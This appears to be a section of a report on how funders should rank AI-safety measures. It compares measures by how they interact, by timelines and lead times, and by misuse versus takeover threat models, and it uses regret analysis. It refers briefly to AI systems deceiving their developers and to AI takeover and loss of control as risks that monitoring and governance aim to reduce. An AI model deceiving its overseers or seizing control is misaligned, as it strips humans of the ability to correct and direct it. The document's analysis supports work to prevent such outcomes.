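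A funder choosing a measure should estimate how much it would add to whatever else is likely to be in place. If the treaty has a 20% chance of adoption whether or not verification exists, verification is worth 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.64 points. That is more than the score for audits, although verification came last when scored alone.

### Karnofsky's playbook and the case for a plan

A funder who doesn't know what others will do may prefer measures that are useful regardless. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, argues for measures that do some good even if they partly succeed, do far more if they fully succeed, and remain useful when people neglect the other measures.

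He lists four: alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful but careful AI companies, and information security. He argues that even a voluntary standard that companies can game might push them to move more carefully and invest more in alignment. He considers helping AI companies the riskiest of the four, and discloses that his wife is president of Anthropic and owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

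Karnofsky contrasts this playbook with a plan, which people need when they will fail unless several things all go right. He thinks the world has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field working on the problem hardly grows, so each measure can improve the odds on its own. Many people disagree because they think the odds of avoiding a takeover are very low.

If safety requires several measures to succeed together, concentrating on a complete set makes more sense. Suppose it requires a treaty, verification, secure data centres and a reliable alignment method, and each has an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that all four succeed is 1 in 10,000. Raising one measure's chance to 50% increases the overall chance to 1 in 2,000, a gain of only 0.04 percentage points. If the other three were certain to succeed, the same improvement would add 40 percentage points. A funder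 who believes all four are necessary should pay for the whole set, or find partners to pay for the rest, before putting much into any one part.

A plan's weakness is that it has to be complete. If safety also requires a fifth measure that nobody thought of, funding the other four may achieve nothing. Karnofsky's preference is therefore a sensible default for a donor acting alone, but a large funder who always followed it would never pay for both the treaty and verification. A small donor can sometimes help a plan too, by funding the one part that others have left out.

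Even the measures in the playbook affect one another. Karnofsky notes that a single convincing demonstration of an AI deceiving its developers, which might come from alignment research, could greatly strengthen the case for standards.

### Scoring sets of measures

Twenty measures form 190 pairs and 1,048,576 possible portfolios, including the empty one. At a minute per judgement, one rater could score the pairs in just over three hours, but scoring every portfolio would take two years without a break. The 208 Peregrine proposals form 21,528 pairs, so a funder would have to shorten that list before scoring even the pairs.

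A quicker alternative is to compare a few complete portfolios that cost the same. One might contain the top measures from the ranked list, another a treaty and everything needed to enforce it, and a third a mix of defences against theft and misuse. Raters then estimate total risk reduction only three times. If they prefer one of the other portfolios to the top-ranked measures, their reasons will probably reveal an interaction that the separate scores missed. Uuk and colleagues surveyed experts on which ten measures would work best together, but reported how often each measure was chosen rather than which combinations the experts chose. The main drawback of comparing portfolios is that raters can choose only from those somebody has proposed.

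Another method is to select the best measure, re-score the others as if it were in place, select the best of those, and so on. Choosing five measures out of 20 this way takes 70 judgements about pairs (19 + 18 + 17 + 16). *Fast and frugal heuristics for portfolio decisions with positive project interactions* (Durbach, Algorta and colleagues, 2020) calculates that choosing 10 out of 50 requires judging 445 of the 1,225 possible pairs, including a final round after the tenth choice. Assessing combinations of three or more measures would add more judgements.

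In their simulations, re-scoring achieved 85% of the available gains once the budget covered 30% of the cost of all the projects. A simpler rule achieved 80%. Under this rule, planners check only whether each project works better with any other, then fund those that do, starting with the best value for money. For 20 measures, that could mean answering as few as 20 questions. Rules that ignored interactions did much worse, though the researchers had deliberately made the interactions large and included only helpful ones.

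Durbach and colleagues also tested how well people find good combinations without help. When projects didn't interact, 51 of 73 students chose a best portfolio. When some projects interacted and students had to discover which ones by trying them, only 16 of 74 succeeded. Those 16 added or removed projects 17.6 times on average, compared with 7.7 for the whole group.

However, re-scoring can miss measures that work much better together. Neither the treaty nor verification would be chosen in the first round, so neither would raise the other's score in the next. The funder can avoid this by also listing the two as a single entry with their combined cost.

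*When to consider synergies in project portfolio decisions* (2005) concludes that how much effort to spend looking for interactions depends on the situation. In many cases a partial search may be enough. Liesiö and colleagues found that including only the largest fifth of the interactions recovered most of the value lost by ignoring them all. For 20 measures in which every pair interacts, that would be 38 of the 190 pairs. The researchers knew which interactions were largest, but a funder would have to guess, perhaps by asking experts which measures they would fund only alongside another and which they would never fund together.

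## How priorities shift with timelines and threat models

How much a measure is worth depends on when the danger comes and what form it takes, and nobody knows either. A funder can still compare measures by describing a few scenarios, estimating how much each measure would reduce risk in each one, and weighting the estimates by probability:

value = *p*₁ × *r*₁ + *p*₂ × *r*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability of a scenario and *r* is how much the measure reduces risk in that scenario. A measure that cuts risk by 5 points in a scenario with a 10% chance, and by 1 point otherwise, reduces expected risk by 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 points. A rater who gives a single benefit score has to do some version of this sum in their head, and others can't substitute their own probabilities.

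### Lead time

Lead time is the time between starting a measure and its first effect on risk. Suppose a set of safety tests would be ready in one year and cut risk by 1 percentage point, while a new kind of secure chip would take six years and cut it by 4 points. Neither helps if the danger comes before it is ready. If the danger does not come in the first year, the tests are worth the full 1 point, and the chip is worth 4 points multiplied by the chance that the danger does not come before year six.

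| Chance of danger before year six | Value of the tests | Value of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 point | 3.2 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 75% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 90% | 1 point | 0.4 points |

The chip is therefore better only if the chance of danger before year six is below 75%. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the fast measure's benefit to the slow one's. If the chip cut risk by only 1.5 points, the threshold would fall to about 33%.

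Even people known for short timelines may put the chance below 75%. Ord's *Broad Timelines* discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. The forecast implies a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current American presidential term and a 35% chance during the next, which ends in January 2033, for a total of 63% over about six years. If the danger comes with that technology, the chip is worth about 1.5 points and still scores higher than the tests.

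Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, has a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. In an essay that Forethought also published, he gives the example of a book on AI risk that needs five years to have a real impact. He sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes sooner, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

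Anything that delays the danger makes slow measures more valuable. If the chance of danger before year six is 80%, the chip is worth 0.8 points. If an international slowdown lowered that chance to 40%, the chip would be worth 2.4 points, and part of that 1.6-point gain should count toward the slowdown's benefit.

Other measures work at once but wear off. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models efforts to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from untrustworthy actors. Once somebody has demonstrated a capability, hardware and algorithms improve and copying it gets cheaper, so more actors want to acquire it and enforcement has to cover more of them. Export controls and rules on cloud access therefore work only for a limited time. Suppose such controls would cut risk by 3 points if the danger arrived within four years, and have no effect after that. Their expected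 benefit is 1.2 points if the chance of danger in those years is 40%, but only 0.3 points if it is 10%. Sytsma recommends using those years to control whatever else an attacker needs to turn the capability into harm, since those inputs may stay scarce for longer.

### Rankings with a built-in deadline

A survey's time horizon can determine much of its ranking. To measure tractability, O'Brien and colleagues asked experts what $10 million could achieve within two years, and the Peregrine interviewers also asked about a two-year period. Experts in the O'Brien survey rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable on that scale. All eight concern either security engineering or a deep understanding of how models work.

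| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and hardened interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |
| Security of the supply chain | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.7 |
| Keys and protection for model weights | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.6 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 |

If a bigger and longer programme raised the tractability of access control to 4.25, access control's promise score would rise to 20.19, tying for third place in the survey. O'Brien and colleagues did not ask the experts about such a programme, but they recommend one for security that would last two to five years and cost more than $10 million. A government that can commit money for five years should probably pay more attention to these areas than to the top of the published ranking.

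Short timelines lead Dickens to favour advocacy over research. According to the summary that Rethink Priorities prepared for his review, much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, but forecasts give a 25–75% chance that it arrives within five to ten years. The summary therefore recommends underfunded work that could produce results sooner, such as civic mobilisation (organising peaceful actions and expert briefings around particular policy decisions). Dickens's own top ideas for reducing extinction risk are talking to policy-makers and writing legislation.

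He believes the field spends too little on short timelines, even if they are unlikely, partly because so much of its money already goes to research. But advocacy also takes time to work. A meeting with a legislator takes a week to arrange, but any resulting law may need years of votes, rule-making and enforcement before it lowers any risk. A funder who expects short timelines should compare when projects would start to work and not assume that advocacy is always faster.

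### Should short timelines get extra weight?

Work on a danger that could arrive early may deserve more money than the danger's probability suggests, because fewer people will have had time to help. This argument goes back to a debate about whether to work on AI risk directly or build up the means to do so later.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that distant threats are hard to see clearly. A researcher who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may find that developers have built another kind. He thought it plausible that research on specific problems in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of later work. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on training, growth and choosing a direction. He made an exception for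 research that has to go through many stages in sequence, because adding people at the end can't make up for a late start.

His advice relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. A year later, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked what changes if AI might come much sooner. He compared work that helps if AI arrives within 20 years ("soon") with work that helps if it arrives in the five decades after that ("later").

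His model starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. If it might take a hundred researcher-years or a hundred thousand, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of success. One more year of work is then ten times as valuable in a field that will receive 100 years in total as in one that will receive 1,000. Writing *S* for soon and *L* for later, the ratio of their values is:

(chance of *S* ÷ chance of *L*) × (relevance of today's work to *S* ÷ relevance to *L*) × (total work on *L* ÷ total work on *S*)

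Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought that scenario less than a quarter as likely.

Cotton-Barratt then built a model in which early work attracts more work, and a 1% boost to a field today is still a 1% boost when AI arrives. A 1% boost takes less work in a smaller field, so the comparison now depends on how much work each field has already had. The median researcher thought the later problem had received three times as much as the earlier one. The ratio is therefore 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models and leaned slightly towards more work on early scenarios.

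His "soon" period ends in 2035. Someone who now considers that period as likely as the following five decades would replace 0.22 with 1, and the models would then give 15 and 3, both in favour of the early scenario. But the other estimates are also out of date, because researchers have since done a great deal of work on systems like today's, which lowers the value of more such work.

*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues against giving short timelines extra weight. The research note compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Preventing an AI takeover is worth less if the future then goes badly for some other reason, such as a coup or a hasty choice of values. By the note's two estimates, a future without a takeover is 29% or 54% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the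 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. The note describes several of the numbers behind these estimates as "illegible guesses".

Its advice differs by occupation. Experienced researchers and policy-makers can start at once, so they should probably concentrate on short timelines. Funders should plan for timelines closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and because they may later be able to pay AI systems to do safety research. People working to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should tentatively plan for longer timelines, such as 2045. So a funder and a researcher could agree on every probability and still be right to rank safety measures differently.

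Concentrating on scenarios where advanced AI arrives early also means giving up work that takes years to complete. Ord regrets having thought for years that there was no time to write another book. He wants governments and academics to hedge more against an early arrival, but thinks people already working on AI risk may be betting on one rather than hedging. They could also lose credibility if a year they have named passes uneventfully.

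### Old scores and faster progress

Raters in 2024 and early 2025 probably expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

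| Who forecast what | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
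| Superforecasters: annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | around 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast is the median from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, when O'Brien and colleagues began collecting ratings. Many of the people who gave those ratings work in the same field as the surveyed researchers. If they shared the field's expectations, they probably overrated research that takes a long time to produce results.

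Correcting for this doesn't necessarily change a ranking. A rater who put the chance of danger before year six at 40% would have valued the secure chip at 2.4 points. Raising the chance to 60% lowers the value to 1.6, which is still higher than the value of the tests. The order changes only for raters whose new estimate is above 75%.

There are also reasons not to overcorrect. Most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, so a jump in test scores doesn't mean that every consequence of AI will come early. *AI 2027*, the best-known aggressive forecast, was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Ord that month, reports that Ord still thought artificial general intelligence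 could easily be more than a decade away.

Scores also become outdated. O'Brien and colleagues asked about a two-year period ending in early 2027, so a funder reading the survey today is getting advice for a period that is nearly over. They acknowledge that new problems had already appeared by the time they published, including some raised by models that reason at length before answering. Surveys would stay useful for longer if they asked for conditional scores, such as a measure's benefit if the danger comes by 2028 and its benefit if it comes after 2035. Readers could then apply their own probabilities and update them each year without surveying the experts again.

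### Misuse or takeover

Threat models can reverse a ranking, as timelines can. Suppose identity checks on customers would remove 30% of the risk that people misuse AI and 2% of the risk that AI takes over, while monitoring of AI agents would remove 5% of misuse risk and 20% of takeover risk. If misuse makes up a share *m* of the total risk and takeover the rest, the checks remove 30*m* + 2(1 − *m*) per cent of the total and monitoring removes 5*m* + 20(1 − *m*) per cent. The checks remove more than monitoring only when *m* is above 18/43, or about 42%.

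| Misuse as a share of total risk | Removed by identity checks | Removed by agent monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.6% | 17% |
| 42% | 13.8% | 13.7% |
| 60% | 18.8% | 11% |

In the Delphi study, 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and about 17% for misalignment. If those figures stand in for misuse and takeover and the harms are equally bad, misuse makes up 55% of the combined risk and identity checks rank above monitoring. Monitoring ranks higher if a takeover is more than about 1.7 times as bad, and many people consider it far worse than a large cyberattack. The choice therefore depends more on how much worse a takeover would be than on the experts' probabilities.

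*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. It starts from the view that loss of control is the default outcome if AI much smarter than people arrives soon.

In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development and later use them to impose a moratorium that might last decades. In "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies in the lead. In "Threat of Sabotage", rival powers hold AI back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

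| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with bad values or conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher rank the off switch first. On their ratings, it stays first under any threat model, because no other scenario has a lower rating on any of the four risks. A reader who cares only about misuse would rank it joint first.

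A halt could still rank below other measures for reasons besides risk. Barnett and Scher say it would delay AI's benefits and be difficult to implement, and they acknowledge that it isn't a complete strategy. The table describes how dangerous each world would be once it existed, but doesn't account for the chance of reaching it. A funder who thinks a halt has a 2% chance of happening might prefer a measure that makes the Light-Touch world somewhat safer. Barnett and Scher partly answer this by asking governments only to build the off switch for now, since people who disagree about whether to halt can agree that governments should be able to.

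### Measures that can help or harm

Some measures reduce risk under one threat model and increase it under another. Moving from Light-Touch to a national project lowers the MIRI rating for misuse from high to low, since one guarded project is easier to secure than many companies. But it raises the ratings for war and lock-in from mid to high. Suppose centralising AI development would halve the risk of misuse and increase the combined risk of war and lock-in by half. It would then reduce total risk only if the risk of misuse was initially larger than the combined risk of war and lock-in.

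Releasing a model's weights, so that anyone can download and run it, raises similar problems. Barnett and Scher expect open release of highly capable models to help people build biological weapons. They also argue that spreading systems that can speed up AI research makes a takeover more likely, because more developers would have to agree to any pause. The research note on timelines mildly favours spreading today's capabilities more widely. AI tools could improve government decisions and defences against disease, though they might also help more people make bioweapons. People who mainly fear that one company or government will control the only powerful AI have a further reason to favour release.

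An average can hide this conflict. Suppose releasing a model's weights would raise risk by 3 points if the main danger is an engineered pandemic, and lower it by 3 points if the main danger is a concentration of power. If the two are equally likely, the expected effect is zero, the same as for a measure that does nothing. But if a study could establish which danger is the main one, the developer could release the weights only if that would lower risk, for an expected reduction of 1.5 points. Raters should therefore record the two effects separately. A developer can also release weights later but can't take them back, which is a reason to wait while the main danger is unknown. The case for waiting is weaker if others will soon release an equally capable model.

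A slowdown can also backfire. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a proposal from Kokotajlo's team for a verified deal between the United States and China to slow AI development, conduct it openly and spread its benefits. It aims to slow development for roughly a decade, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Kokotajlo considers it the least bad plan he knows of. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, names Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, among the people behind it.

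The post *Plan A by AI 2040* discusses the objection that a race after a deal collapsed would be faster and more dangerous than a race with no deal at all. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% with no deal, 4% if a deal holds and 20% if it breaks down. The deal then lowers risk only if it has more than a 62.5% chance of holding. If the risk with no deal is also 20%, the deal is worth trying however likely it is to fail. The objection is much weaker if speed is not a major cause of risk, and the post expresses doubt that it is.

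Such a deal needs a lot of political will, which a funder can treat as another uncertainty about the future. In the earlier treaty example, verification is a better choice than outside audits if the chance of a treaty is above about 15%.

### Regret and robustness

When people can't agree on probabilities, a funder can start with a sensitivity table, which shows how each measure performs in each scenario. The table below uses invented figures for four measures of equal cost. The first three columns show risk reduction in points.

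| Measure | Misuse soon | Takeover soon | Takeover later | Expected reduction | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 6 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Long-term alignment research | 0 | 0.5 | 6 | 3.15 | 0 | 4 |
| Incident reporting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The expected reductions assume probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% for the three scenarios. Long-term research has the largest expected reduction. If the probability of misuse stays at 20%, long-term research ranks above monitoring as long as the probability of a later takeover is above about 38%. Two board members who put that probability at 45% and 60% would fund the same thing, so they don't need to settle their disagreement.

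Regret is how much less a measure achieves in a scenario than the best available measure would have. If the danger turns out to be misuse, a funder who chose monitoring gets 0.5 points instead of the 4 from DNA screening, a regret of 3.5. The minimax regret rule uses no probabilities and picks the measure whose largest regret is smallest, which here is monitoring.

A more cautious funder might choose incident reporting, which has the best worst case. It cuts risk by 1 point whatever happens, but its expected reduction is less than a third of that from long-term research. This illustrates the usual objection to looking for robust measures, which is that the search can favour those that do little in every scenario. A list of such measures would be easy to defend but might not prevent a catastrophe in any scenario.

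Minimax regret partly meets the objection, because it penalises a measure for missing a large opportunity. But it gives a scenario with a 1% chance as much influence as one with a 90% chance. Adding an option that nobody picks can also change the result, as it can with rescaled scores. Suppose the options now include an international laboratory that would cut the risk of a later takeover by 8 points but raise misuse risk by 1 point by publishing its methods. The largest regret is then 5 for the laboratory, 5 for monitoring and still 4 for long-term research, so the rule picks research instead of monitoring.

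Robustness across scenarios is most useful as a criterion for work that is cheap, or that a funder needs before making larger choices. Barnett and Scher marked which of four scenarios each of their most important research questions would help in. Forecasting what models will be able to do, and tracking how much computing power they need, would help to some degree in all four. Working out how a national project could gain a decisive advantage over other countries would help in only two. A funder could reasonably pay for the forecasting now and postpone the research on national advantage until a national project looks likely.

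A funder can also hedge by combining measures that are not robust on their own. Splitting the budget between DNA screening and long-term research, with half the benefit from each, gives reductions of 2, 0.25 and 3 points. The largest regret is then 3, lower than for monitoring or any other single measure in the original table. However, the expected reduction is also lower, about 2 points instead of 3.15 on the probabilities above. Cotton-Barratt similarly suggests separate efforts aimed at early and late AI instead of one strategy for both.

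Small donors have less need to diversify their own giving. If most of the field's money already goes to preventing early AI takeover, a small donor can make overall spending more balanced by giving everything to DNA screening. Copying the field's mix would leave the gap almost as large.
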